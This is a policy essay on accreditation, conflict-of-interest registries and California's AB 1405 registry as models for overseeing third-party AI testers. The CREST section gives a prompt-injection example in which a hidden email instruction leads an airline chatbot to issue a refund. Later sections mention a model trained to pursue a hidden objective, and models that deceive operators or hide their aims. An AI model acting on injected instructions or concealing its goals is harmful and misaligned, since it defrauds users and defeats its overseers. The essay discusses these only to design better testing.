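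FedRAMP's list is useful because it shows which cloud services each assessor has examined, so a government department can ask other departments how well those services turned out. FedRAMP can also publicly mark an assessor as in remediation while it corrects its faults. An AI registry would need a similar intermediate status, because removing the only qualified tester in a specialism could stop that kind of testing.

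### CREST's accreditation for testing AI systems

CREST introduced two AI accreditations in the summer of 2026, and buyers could easily confuse them. The first covers firms that use AI in their penetration tests, and was announced on CREST's website on 28 July (Simpson, 2026). For this accreditation, CREST added a section on responsible use of AI to its general requirements for companies and an annex to its penetration-testing standard. The second, Security Testing of AI, followed in August and covers firms that test AI systems.

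Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* names the first ten firms to receive an AI accreditation. They received the one for using AI in penetration testing, which doesn't show whether they are also good at testing AI systems.

To accredit a firm for Security Testing of AI, CREST examines its technical expertise, staff competence, methods and tools, quality controls, and how it identifies AI-specific risks. CREST also looks at the evidence behind the firm's conclusions, according to Tarre (2026) in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*. The accreditation covers generative AI, including products built on large language models.

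Firms have to be able to test the whole system around a model, including its standing instructions, the documents it retrieves, its memory, the tools it can use and any other software that acts on its output. For example, if an airline's chatbot reads customers' emails and can issue refunds, an attacker could hide an instruction in an email telling it to refund $5,000. A test of the whole system would include sending such an email and checking whether the refund tool has a spending limit. A tester who only chatted with the model might never find this weakness.

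Applicants must already hold CREST's Penetration Testing Accreditation or apply for it at the same time. Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* reports that firms outside CREST's membership can apply. Individual testers don't need CREST qualifications. Under CREST's *Our Accreditation Standards*, assessors consider their skills and experience along with any qualifications they hold. This helps people who learned to red-team models in a research group without taking a security exam.

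The accreditation suits a firm that tests a bank's chatbot much better than it suits most organisations that test frontier models. It concerns security, and a model can be secure against attackers but still contain dangerous information about viruses or deceive its operators. SecureBio, Apollo and METR would also have to qualify in penetration testing, which has little to do with biology or with much of Apollo's and METR's work.

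Simpson describes the requirements as "technology-agnostic", so they should not go out of date when a new kind of model appears. For the same reason, they probably can't prescribe particular tests, so two accredited firms could test the same chatbot differently and reach different conclusions. According to CREST's code, accreditation prescribes the method and rigour of the work but "does not underwrite the result".

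Another limitation is that full reassessments are infrequent compared with model releases. Members resubmit their policies and procedures every year, and CREST reserves the right to reassess them fully every three years. At the pace Kalkar and colleagues describe, a leading developer would release about 18 models in those three years.

### NANDO and the PIP breast implants

The European Union has the largest public system for approving organisations that assess products. Before manufacturers can sell certain lifts, pressure vessels or medical devices, they need an assessment by a notified body, usually a private company that a national government has approved. The European Commission lists these bodies in a public database called NANDO.

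A national authority first checks that the applicant is competent and independent, often relying on a certificate from the national accreditor. It then notifies the Commission and the other member states. Under the EU's general rules, they have two weeks to object if the applicant has accreditation, and two months if it doesn't. An approved body gets a four-digit number, which often appears beside the CE mark on products it has assessed. Customers can use the number to look up the body in a database that shows which laws, products and procedures the approval covers and records suspensions and withdrawals. National authorities handle complaints, and the Commission can investigate if it doubts that a body is still competent.

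NANDO does not publish the assessments. Manufacturers can also choose a body in any member state, and they pay it directly.

The limits of this system became clear in 2010, when Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, was found to have filled many of its breast implants for years with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. About 300,000 women around the world had PIP implants. TÜV Rheinland, a large German notified body, had certified the company's quality system since 1997.

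TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's staff hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. The inspectors examined procedures and paperwork, but did not test the implants or look at the company's purchasing records, which might have shown that PIP was buying far too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, and a court sent PIP's founder to prison in 2013.

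In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty under the old rules to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to act only if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. French courts nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

TÜV Rheinland's approval as a notified body was genuine, and a surgeon who looked it up in NANDO would have found no warning. The approval showed that TÜV Rheinland could carry out the checks the law required, but those checks were poor at catching a manufacturer that lied. EU law now requires notified bodies to visit makers of higher-risk devices unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples of their products.

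An AI tester who reads a developer's safety documents and interviews its staff on agreed dates is in much the same position as TÜV Rheinland's inspectors. A registry entry could show whether the tester ran the model, inspected the logs or only read what the company supplied, though it can't make a limited check more thorough. Gujarat's factory auditors were also certified, yet many of their readings were false. Accreditation works best as a minimum requirement, alongside rules on payment and independent re-checks.

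### Whether AI testing has methods to accredit

An accreditor can check a paint laboratory by sending it a sample with a known amount of lead, but nobody has an equivalent sample for testing how well a laboratory measures deceptiveness in AI models. ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to validate any method they invent by showing that it measures what they claim. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that methods for evaluating AI are still maturing, and that most of them measure what text models can do rather than how the models affect people.

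If accreditors went ahead anyway, they might reward tidy paperwork. They could also lock in a bad method, because a tester that had spent a year getting accredited for it would be reluctant to change. Developers could then train their models to do well on it. This is a strong objection to accrediting anyone for "AI safety testing" in general, but a much weaker one to accrediting testers for particular tests that others can repeat with similar results.

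Accreditors already limit accreditation to narrow types of work. NATA's *Securus Consulting Group* is a public entry for a Canberra security laboratory that gained accreditation on 29 May 2026. The accreditation covers the evaluation of information technology products against one international set of security criteria and is not a general endorsement of the laboratory's security work. In Britain, UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2025) for the accounting firm KPMG covers security tests of computer products under the NCSC's rules.

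An AI tester's scope could be just as specific, for example "measuring how often a text model gives prohibited instructions on nerve agents, in English, through black-box access". An accreditor could check the questions, the scoring and whether a second team got similar results. The same tester might also give an opinion on whether the model hides its aims, but would have to label that opinion as outside its accreditation. Laboratories can already get a flexible scope, under which the accreditor approves their procedure for updating methods rather than each new version. AI testers would need this because their questions go out of date quickly.

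Proficiency tests check whether a tester can do the work described in its narrow scope. Suppose an examiner plants ten separate weaknesses in a model, and a tester passes by finding at least eight. A good tester with a 90% chance of finding each one would pass about 93% of the time, and a poor tester with a 60% chance would pass about 17% of the time. With 20 weaknesses and a pass mark of 16, the good tester would pass 96% of the time and the poor one only 5%. The examiner should also include some models with no planted weaknesses, to catch testers who report problems in every model.

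An experiment that Anthropic published in March 2025 shows that such a test is feasible. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could question the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. An examiner would therefore have to give all candidates the same access, and a pass with access to weights and training data would be weak evidence of how well a tester works without them.

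The teams in that experiment knew they were in one, and people tend to be more careful when they know someone is checking their work. Tests hidden in routine work avoid this problem. The Houston Forensic Science Center completed 901 such tests between 2015 and 2018, and its analysts recognised only 51 (about 6%) as tests.

Hidden tests would be harder to arrange in AI than in forensics. A forensic laboratory handles thousands of similar samples, but a frontier tester may have three clients and would be suspicious of an unknown company with a powerful new model. The examiner would probably need a developer's help, for instance to add a weakness to one of several versions of a real model or to plant false incidents in the logs that an embedded assessor reads. The developer could warn a tester it wanted to keep using. To reduce that risk, the accreditor should choose the weakness and the date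 itself, and tell as few of the developer's employees as possible.

### Small testers and unpaid researchers

Accreditation takes up a larger share of a small organisation's resources. If the paperwork took one employee half a year, that would use 10% of a five-person organisation's working time for the year, but only 0.1% for a firm of 500. Large consulting firms would qualify easily, and they are the most likely to sell developers' products or have developers as clients. So a demanding scheme could reduce the share of testers who are independent.

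Some entry requirements exclude people regardless of budget. CHECK testers need a security clearance, which usually requires several years' residence in Britain. This would rule out most of the people who now test frontier models. The requirement may be reasonable for testing government networks, but it would make little sense for testing whether a chatbot encourages self-harm.

CREST has tried to help newcomers with two preliminary stages, called Pathway and Pathway+. Companies have up to four years to reach full accreditation from Pathway and two from Pathway+, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *CREST introduces a staged pathway for advancement to globally-recognised CREST cybersecurity accreditation*. Until then, they may not call themselves members, and CREST's complaints process doesn't cover them. An AI scheme could copy the stages but should accept complaints about companies at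 every stage, since new testers are probably the most likely to make mistakes. Narrow scopes of accreditation would also help small organisations. For example, three biologists could qualify to test one kind of biological risk without showing that they can break into a network.

Many useful testers would never apply for accreditation. Academics, journalists and curious users find flaws in released products, often without pay, and developers can make this risky for them. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed the policies of seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside research. Their terms of service often banned the attacks researchers need to try, and companies sometimes suspended the accounts of people who reported flaws. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a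 safe harbour for this work.

A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to sue people who test its system in good faith and not to close their accounts. Researchers who look for flaws in ordinary software already have some protection from similar promises by companies and from a US Justice Department policy on good-faith research. Suppose a teacher notices that a homework chatbot gives pupils advice on self-harm after a long conversation. To find out how often this happens, she would have to provoke the advice deliberately, perhaps 20 times, which might break the terms of service. A safe harbour would let her do this and publish the result. In return, she would have to tell the developer first, leave other users' data alone and give it a reasonable time to fix the problem.

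The protection is weak if the developer alone decides who acted in good faith, because embarrassing findings may affect its judgement. A university or another outside body could hear appeals from researchers who lose their accounts. If a law creates a list of approved testers, it should also state that people not on the list may still test released products and publish their findings.

When tests involve the most dangerous subjects, developers have difficulty identifying genuine researchers. Someone who repeatedly asks a model how to make a virus more contagious may be a researcher, or may falsely claim to be one once the company notices the requests. For such tests, a developer could reasonably require researchers to register their plans in advance, provided that an outside body decided whom to turn away.

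## Public registries that show a practitioner's record

Accreditation lists show that an organisation met a standard when it was last checked, but they seldom show who pays the organisation or what has gone wrong in its work since. Three American registries do publish such details, covering stockbrokers, doctors who receive money from drug and device makers, and firms that audit listed companies. All three have existed long enough for researchers to study whether they change anyone's behaviour.

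### The register of audit firms

An audit firm must register with the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, before it can audit an American public company or securities broker, or do a substantial part of such an audit. According to the PCAOB's *Section 2. Registration and Reporting*, the firm pays a fee and files an application. The PCAOB then has 45 days to approve the application, ask for more information or give notice of a hearing. It approves firms whose registration fits its duty to protect investors and promote "informative, accurate, and independent audit reports". Applications become public after the decision, except for details the PCAOB agrees to keep confidential because they are proprietary or legally protected.

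Firms themselves supply most of the later information. The PCAOB's *Registration and Reporting Resources* lists an annual report, due by 30 June, and special reports, due within 30 days, on events such as a change of name or certain legal proceedings. The public list of firms draws on the annual reports, so some details can be a year out of date.

This reliance on firms' own filings let inactive firms stay registered. In August 2024, 80 of the 1,544 registered firms had neither filed a report nor paid their fee for two years, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *SEC Approves New PCAOB Procedure That Revokes Delinquent Firms’ Registrations*. The board can now remove such a firm, but must first write to it, publish its name and give it 60 days to ask to remain registered.

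A firm that asks to withdraw from the register must stop auditing public companies and describe itself as "registered – withdrawal request pending". The board can delay the withdrawal for up to 18 months while it inspects or investigates the firm, and an open disciplinary case normally delays it until the case ends. An AI registry would need a similar rule, or a tester accused of hiding a payment could resign and avoid the investigation.

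### Naming the partner on each audit

Since 2017, audit firms have also had to name the partner who led each audit of a public company. The PCAOB's Form AP records the company, the date of the audit report, the office that issued it, and the partner's full name and ten-digit number. It also lists other accounting firms that did at least 5% of the work, measured in hours. The firm certifies the form and must file a corrected version if it finds a mistake. Partners who change firms get a new number, but the new firm must list their old ones, so the public can follow their work across firms.

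The firm normally has 35 days to file the form after the audit report first appears in a filing with the SEC. The public can search the forms in AuditorSearch, a database that the PCAOB updates daily. Users had made more than 2.2 million searches by the end of 2022.

It's less clear that naming partners improved their work. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found that audit quality and fees rose significantly in the first year. Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, compared companies subject to the rule with others that were not. They found immediate effects only on some measures of quality, for some kinds of company and with some comparison groups. A large effect should not depend so much on the choice of comparison group.

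Naming the lead evaluator would be useful in AI testing even if it didn't make anyone more careful. Readers could check whether that person had recently worked for the developer, and a registry could connect reports by the same person at different organisations.

### What audit inspectors publish

PCAOB inspectors examine a firm every year if it audits more than 100 listed companies, and most other firms at least once every three years. They select some audits at random and others because the risk of error is high, and the firm has no say in which ones. The inspectors read the working papers and interview the audit team. If they still suspect a deficiency after discussing it with the firm, they describe it in writing, and the firm can reply before the PCAOB decides whether to publish it.

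| Part of the report | What it covers | When the public sees it |
|---|---|---|
| I.A | Audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion | On publication |
| I.B | Other breaches of the PCAOB's standards or rules | On publication |
| I.C | Breaches or possible breaches of independence rules | On publication |
| II | Criticisms of the firm's quality controls | Only if the firm fails to deal with them within 12 months |

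Keeping Part II secret for 12 months gives firms a strong reason to fix their quality controls, but a company that hires a firm during that time doesn't know about the criticisms. If the firm fixes the problems in time, the public never finds out. Otherwise, the PCAOB can publish the criticisms. On 1 September 2026, the PCAOB (2026) published more of two earlier reports because quality-control problems had not been resolved to its satisfaction.

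The reports also replace the audited companies' names with labels such as "Issuer A", so shareholders can't tell whether their own company's audit was defective. The PCAOB warns readers not to treat the reports as a balanced report card. Inspectors look for risky audits, and a badly done audit may still have approved accurate accounts.

People compare firms by their Part I.A findings anyway. Among the Big Four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC), the share of inspected audits with such a finding fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, according to a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), a Columbia Law School site. Ernst & Young's share fell from 37% to 28% and then 5%. The CAQ (2026), the audit industry's association, reported an average of 13% for the six largest firms, half the previous year's figure, and credited the firms' efforts to improve.

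The post was sceptical. It put the chance that random variation produced the Big Four's latest improvement at about 1 in 14,000. That makes luck very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a change in how inspectors chose or judged the audits. Under the Trump administration, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Firms can challenge a draft report before the board and then ask the SEC to review it, and the law keeps both steps secret. The dates of the four reports were spread over nine weeks, which might mean some firms had contested their findings.

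None of this proves that the regulator went easy on the firms, which had already been improving, and the post described its explanation as speculative. But outsiders can't settle the question because they can't see which findings the board dropped. An AI registry could avoid some of this doubt by publishing how many draft findings it changed after an objection, even if it kept the details confidential.

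A registry should also avoid ranking testers by failure rate. The PCAOB inspected 64 audits at each of the Big Four, but an AI tester may complete only five major evaluations in a year. One bad evaluation would give it a 20% failure rate, which might drop to zero the next year even if the tester hadn't improved.

### Sanctions against auditors

When the PCAOB finds violations, it can censure a firm or an individual, fine them or limit their right to audit. It posts every settled order. Fines in 2025 auditing cases came to $17.6 million, according to JD Supra's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*. That was half the 2024 total but above the average for 2020 to 2024, so the drop is weak evidence that the regulator has become more lenient.

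Contested cases can stay hidden much longer. The PCAOB's *Enforcement Actions* explains that a request for SEC review suspends the sanction, and the law forbids the PCAOB to report it until the SEC lifts the suspension. Investigations and hearings are also confidential. A firm that admits a fault and settles therefore gets a public record at once, while a firm that appeals can appear to have a clean record throughout the appeal, even if the case against it is stronger. The delay protects innocent firms but also gives guilty ones a reason to appeal.

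### BrokerCheck

BrokerCheck publishes far more about people whose cases are unresolved. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, runs the free website, where investors can look up a stockbroker. An entry shows the broker's employment history, current registrations, and qualifying exams passed. It also lists customer disputes, disciplinary events, and certain criminal and financial matters, such as bankruptcies. FINRA does not release exam scores or failed attempts.

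Brokers, their employers and regulators supply the information on standard forms. Firms generally have 30 days to report a new event, and BrokerCheck usually shows it the business day after they report it. According to FINRA, some entries concern pending cases or unproven allegations. Since August 2010, BrokerCheck has also included many complaints more than two years old that never led to a settlement or ruling.

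Brokers stay in the database for ten years after their registration ends. After that, FINRA keeps publishing entries only for those with certain serious matters on their record, such as some criminal convictions and final regulatory penalties. This stops brokers from hiding a bad record by leaving the industry for a few years.

Brokers can add a comment to their own entry and dispute its accuracy. In a dispute, FINRA asks whoever reported the information to verify it, and corrects the entry if it was wrong. Removing an accurate record of a complaint that the broker considers unfounded requires expungement. The broker normally asks arbitrators to find that the allegation was false, clearly mistaken or factually impossible, or that the broker was not involved in the alleged misconduct. A court must then confirm the decision.

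For years, brokers could seek expungement in a separate case against their own employer, which often had no reason to oppose them, and the customer might not take part. Honigsberg and Jacob (2021), in *Deleting Misconduct*, found that brokers who had won an expungement were about three times as likely as the average broker to engage in new misconduct. The process was therefore removing information that would have helped investors. Since FINRA tightened the rules in 2023, separate requests go to three specially qualified arbitrators, who must agree unanimously, and state regulators can attend and object.

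An AI registry should be more cautious than BrokerCheck about publishing unproven complaints. A broker's customer is usually the person harmed by bad advice, but an AI tester's client is the developer, which may complain because the tester was too strict. If every complaint appeared immediately, a developer could retaliate for a harsh report by damaging the tester's record. The registry could publish a complaint once an independent reviewer found enough evidence to investigate, and then add the result of the investigation.

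### How many advisers had a record of misconduct

Egan, Matvos and Seru used BrokerCheck to study the whole profession in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019). They collected the records of about 1.2 million people who worked as financial advisers in the United States between 2005 and 2015. They counted events such as settled customer disputes, awards to customers, final regulatory penalties and firings after allegations as misconduct, but excluded pending and dismissed complaints.

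About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms the share exceeded 15%. Roughly a third of those with a record were repeat offenders. In an earlier version of the paper, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016) found that past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Investors could therefore use the records to help judge the risk of future misconduct. The database leaves out expunged complaints, so the true share of advisers with a history of misconduct was probably somewhat higher.

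About half of financial advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those who did found another job in the industry within a year. Roughly 72 of every 100 offenders therefore stayed in the industry, 50 in their old jobs and 22 in new ones. The new employers almost certainly knew about the misconduct, because anyone could look it up for free.

Egan and colleagues attribute this partly to differences between customers. Misconduct was concentrated in firms that served ordinary households, and in counties with less education, more elderly people and higher incomes. Some firms could do well with customers who never checked an adviser's record, while others attracted customers who did.

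AI developers would look up a tester's record, but some might prefer a lenient tester. A registry of conduct therefore needs someone besides the client to act on it, such as a regulator that can suspend a tester or a fund administrator that can refuse to assign them.

### Open Payments

Open Payments lists what drug and device makers pay American doctors, certain other health workers such as nurse practitioners, and teaching hospitals. Congress created it in 2010, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main federal health insurance programmes, began publishing the data in 2014. An entry shows the recipient, the company, the amount, the date, the kind of payment and often the related product. Small items such as a cup of coffee usually fall below the reporting threshold.

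For 2024, CMS (2025) reported $3.33 billion in general payments, which include meals, travel and consulting fees. Companies also paid $8.52 billion for research, and doctors and their close relatives held ownership or investment interests worth $1.34 billion in the reporting companies.

The companies, not the doctors, supply this information and can be fined for failing to report it. Recipients can check the records before publication. CMS's *Review and Dispute for Covered Recipients* gives them from 1 April to 15 May to dispute a record, and the companies then have about two weeks to correct it. CMS publishes the data by the end of June and updates it early the next year with later corrections.

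CMS does not decide who is right in a dispute. Doctors have to settle it directly with the company, according to *Open Payments Pre-Publication Review and Dispute*, a 2021 notice by the Michigan State Medical Society. If they can't agree, CMS publishes the company's version and marks it as disputed. Open Payments contains no disciplinary records, because most of these payments are legal. A doctor who took $50,000 for honest research and one who took it for promotional dinners would both appear, though in different categories.

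Companies can delay the publication of payments for research on a new product until regulators approve the product or four years have passed. This protects their plans from competitors, but it hides the payments while the research is under way. A similar delay would be more harmful in AI, where a model may be obsolete long before four years have passed.

Requiring payers to report what they give would suit AI testing well. At present, readers depend mainly on what testers choose to disclose. If developers also had to report every fee, grant and free credit they give testers, a registry's staff could compare the two accounts. For example, if a developer reported $400,000 in credits and the tester had declared only "free access", the staff could ask the tester to correct the declaration.

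### Whether publishing the payments changed anything

The evidence suggests that disclosure has a small effect at most on industry payments to physicians. Some states required disclosure before the national system began. *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2021) compares changes in payments in those states with changes in the rest of the country. National disclosure reduced payments by about 2% on average, and by less for heavily marketed drugs and for doctors who prescribed a lot, where companies have most reason to pay.

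Studies of earlier state disclosure laws have had mixed results on prescribing. Pham-Kanter, Alexander and Nair (2012) found that the laws in Maine and West Virginia had little or no effect on whether doctors chose cheaper generic drugs. In a later study, Guo, Sriram and Manchanda compared doctors in Massachusetts with those just across the state border. After Massachusetts's disclosure law took effect in 2009, prescriptions there fell in all three classes of drug they examined. The researchers thought the most likely reason was that doctors began to monitor themselves. But the law also restricted gifts, so disclosure may not explain the whole decline.

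Patients seem to have taken little notice. In a 2014 national survey, only about 5% of adults knew whether their own doctor had received industry payments. Kanter and colleagues (2019) surveyed people before and two years after the national data came out. In the second survey, respondents were more likely to know that such information was public, but no more likely to know whether their own doctor had been paid.

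Low awareness is only part of the explanation. Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021) ran a field experiment with about 1,900 patients whose doctors had ties to industry. Some patients received a letter disclosing the payments before their appointment. The letters improved patients' knowledge but had no detectable effect on their trust in the doctor or on whether they kept the appointment. Patients may have had good reasons to stay, since a doctor who advises drug companies may also be a leading expert, and finding another doctor takes time.

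Researchers have also matched the published payments to prescribing records and repeatedly found that doctors who receive money from a company prescribe more of its drugs. Much of this work would have been impossible without a public database. The most useful readers of an AI registry might likewise be researchers, journalists and rival testers, even if most of the public never looked at it.

### A clean record in one register says little about the others

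The three registries hold different kinds of information, and it's easy to mistake one kind for another.

| What the register records | What a reader can learn | Example | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Whether a person or firm is allowed to do the work | The PCAOB's list of audit firms | Whether they do it well |
| Competence | Whether they passed a check of their skills | The exams listed on BrokerCheck | Whether they used those skills in a particular case |
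| Conduct | Whether anyone has found fault with their work | BrokerCheck's disclosures and the PCAOB's inspection reports | What nobody has reported or examined |
| Financial ties | Who has paid them, and how much | Open Payments | Whether the money affected their judgement |

An AI tester could be on the official list, have passed a proficiency test in biology and never have had a complaint, yet get 60% of its income from one developer. The first three kinds of register would show an excellent record, and only the fourth would reveal the alarming financial tie. A university group could have no financial ties to industry but also no evidence that it can test an unreleased model.

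An empty conduct record can mean either that a tester's work is good or that nobody has checked it. A registry should therefore show how many of the tester's evaluations independent reviewers have examined. Finding no serious faults in 12 reviews is reassuring, though a tester that had serious faults in one evaluation in ten would still have a 28% chance of that result if the reviewers picked the 12 at random.

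### Whether disclosure is enough

Many people would rely on disclosure instead of banning ties. Disclosure costs little, keeps scarce experts in the field and lets readers decide whom to trust. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observed in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every conflict-of-interest policy includes disclosure. But it protects readers only if they notice it, discount the advice by roughly the right amount and can get advice elsewhere, and if it doesn't make the expert's advice worse.

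In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested part of this argument with jars of coins. Volunteers earned money by guessing how much each jar was worth, but saw it only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who could examine the jar more closely sent them a suggested value. Some advisers earned more when the volunteer's guess was accurate. Others earned more when it was too high, and in some of these cases the volunteers knew about the incentive.

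Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when the volunteers didn't know about the incentive, and about $24 when they did. Volunteers who knew about it discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and they earned less than volunteers who had not been told.

Cain and colleagues gave two reasons why advisers may exaggerate after disclosing a conflict of interest. They may expect the listener to discount what they say, or they may feel morally licensed to exaggerate because the listener has been warned. A follow-up paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), found support for both explanations. It also found that showing people biased and unbiased advice side by side was a partial remedy, because it helped them discount the biased advice. For AI, this supports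 paying for a second test by someone without the conflict of interest and publishing the two sets of results together.

Disclosure can also pressure people to follow advice they distrust. A patient who learns that a surgeon earns money from an implant may trust the advice less but find it harder to refuse, because refusing would seem to accuse the surgeon of greed. This is less of a problem for AI test reports, since most readers never meet the tester.

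Deck and Tracy's later experiments, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also used jars of coins but were more realistic because the advisers had reputations to protect. They again concluded that disclosure could make the bias worse, but also that it might be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Such competition depends on clients who want accurate advice and can eventually tell whether they got it, and AI testing often meets neither condition.

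*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews the disagreement over whether disclosure helps. In some experiments, feedback, sanctions and social norms reduced the harmful effects of disclosure. But Cain and Banker argued that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Doctors with a conflict usually believe their own advice, so neither they nor their patients know how much bias to correct for.

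AI testers are closer to doctors than to the advisers in the coin-jar experiments, because they can be biased without being dishonest. Those advisers also gave a number, so a listener could subtract a few dollars to allow for bias. Readers who know about a conflict can't make a similar adjustment when a report concludes that a developer's safeguards are "adequate", and can only decide whether to believe it.

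Advice in the experiments was also biased when the conflict was undisclosed, so the results don't justify keeping conflicts secret. The experiments also show that disclosure is too weak for large conflicts, such as a tester's shares in the developer or a fee that depends on the result. Disclosure is usually enough for small or distant ties, such as a job at the developer ten years ago, because readers who discount the report by too much or too little will not be far wrong.

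A disclosure requirement may do more good before a conflict exists than after. In experiments where advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict, many declined when they knew they would have to disclose it. Testers should therefore have to publish a new financial tie before they start an evaluation, while they can still refuse the money or hand the work to someone else.

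## Laws that register or qualify AI auditors

California is building a registry of AI auditors, but the registry will publish far less about them than BrokerCheck publishes about stockbrokers. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates the registry, and SB 813, which lets the state designate specially qualified auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs).

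State Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1405 in February 2025, and a Senate committee shelved it that August. A year later the Senate revived the bill, rewrote most of it on 25 August 2026 and passed it on 30 August, according to the legislative record in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Anything written about the bill in 2025 may therefore be wrong about the law.

### What AB 1405 requires

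California's Government Operations Agency must open the registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Auditors will pay an annual fee and must show their registration number in all advertising for covered audits.

Registration involves no exam or inspection. An auditor gives the agency the following information, and the agency publishes it:

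1. The auditor's business name.
2. Its contact details.
3. The California laws under which it conducts covered audits.
4. Any relevant certifications or accreditations.
5. A description of the auditor and its services, in up to 500 words.
6. Its standard operating procedure, which names the standards it applies and explains the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate or reliable.

The auditor may redact trade secrets from the procedure. It must report any important change within 90 days. The agency adds the registration number and a prominent statement that registration is not an endorsement by the state.

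Registered auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards, where suitable ones exist, and keep their evidence for at least ten years. Their audit reports must include the scope, the results and the evidence for them, and whether the company followed its own safety protocols. The reports must also list any material gaps in access or information and anything the auditor didn't assess, for example because they had four days for testing instead of 20.

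Under AB 1405, an auditor's report goes to the audited company. The bill doesn't require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state, so people who use the registry will see who the auditors are but not what they found.

The fee could be too high for small testers. The agency expects the scheme to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, and the law lets it charge auditors up to the reasonable cost of running it. If fees had to raise $5 million, each auditor would pay $100,000 a year if 50 registered, or $10,000 if 500 did. A large consulting firm could easily pay either, but $100,000 might be a researcher's salary at a five-person non-profit. The agency doesn't have to recover the full cost from auditors, and it would be wise to charge them less.

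### Whether a voluntary red-team test is a covered audit

The 2025 draft covered only audits that a state statute required an independent auditor to perform, so it clearly excluded a red-team test that no statute required. The law now covers any audit "conducted to assess internal controls, processes, or systems" that an AI model needs to comply with state law. A voluntary audit can be covered if it examines something the law requires.

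California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is the most relevant statute for frontier models. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing the risks of their models, and to comply with it. If a developer's framework promises a safeguard, the law may therefore require the developer to have it.

Suppose a tester spends two weeks trying to get a new model to explain how to make a nerve agent. If the aim is to learn what the model knows, the test is probably not a covered audit, because the tester is measuring the model rather than a control. But if the developer has committed in its framework to a filter that blocks such requests, and hires the tester to find out whether the filter works, the tester is assessing a control that state law arguably requires, even if the prompts are exactly the same.

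The tester could still reply that this isn't an audit at all. AB 1405 doesn't define the word, and a red-team test usually ends in a list of weaknesses, with no conclusion about whether the company obeyed the law. Under the most natural reading of the text, common kinds of testing would fall out as follows:

| Test | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A capability evaluation of a model without safeguards | Probably not | It measures the model, not a control |
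| An academic's unpaid attempt to break a public chatbot | Probably not | It is research, with no conclusion about compliance |
| A red-team test of a safeguard promised in the developer's framework | Uncertain | The safeguard may be legally necessary, but the test may not be an audit |
| A review of whether the developer followed its framework | Yes | It assesses processes that state law requires |

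METR's embedded team at Anthropic might eventually conduct covered audits. It would then have to register even though it takes no fee, because the ban on unregistered auditors applies to conducting a covered audit as well as selling one.

The ban applies to any "person", and the definition of a covered audit doesn't require the auditor to be an outsider. But only those who assess AI "on behalf of a third party" count as AI auditors, and only AI auditors can register. Under a literal reading, a developer's own compliance team would need a registration that it couldn't get. A court would be unlikely to accept such an odd result, but the agency should rule it out in its regulations.

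Because this definition depends heavily on a test's purpose, some testers may try to avoid it by describing their work as research. The Act gives the state few clear ways to stop them. A registered auditor who breaks the rules can lose its registration, but the Act sets no specific penalty for someone who never registered. The attorney general might be able to use California's general law against unlawful business practices. The uncertainty is hardest on small, honest testers, who must either pay for a registration they may not need or risk breaking the law. Published examples from the agency would help them more than a longer definition.

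### The independence rules

AB 1405 goes well beyond disclosure. A registered auditor must meet several standards for every covered audit:

- It may not audit a company if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable payment for the audit doesn't count as such a tie by itself.
- It may not evaluate its own work, including anything that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the company.
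- Nobody may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the company while working on its audit.
- It may not assign anyone whom the company employed in the previous 12 months, if that person's job involved material responsibility for the subject of the audit or material participation in it.
- The audit team must have the necessary knowledge and skills between them.

The general rule on ties is broad enough to cover arrangements that a list might miss. For example, Accenture sells a joint product with Anthropic, and this relationship could reasonably be expected to affect its judgement. Accenture would have difficulty defending a covered audit of Anthropic, but it could still do other kinds of testing there.

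A general rule is weak because auditors apply it to themselves. The law sets no limit on the share of an auditor's income that may come from one company, and no threshold for shareholdings. It doesn't mention gifts, free credits or relatives' investments. It doesn't expressly ban contingent fees either, though a bonus for a favourable result would almost certainly fail the general test. An auditor that earned 90% of its income from one developer could argue that every payment was reasonable compensation. The words "by itself" leave the agency room to disagree. The agency may also adopt further standards on independence, and has until 2029 to set numerical limits under the general rule.

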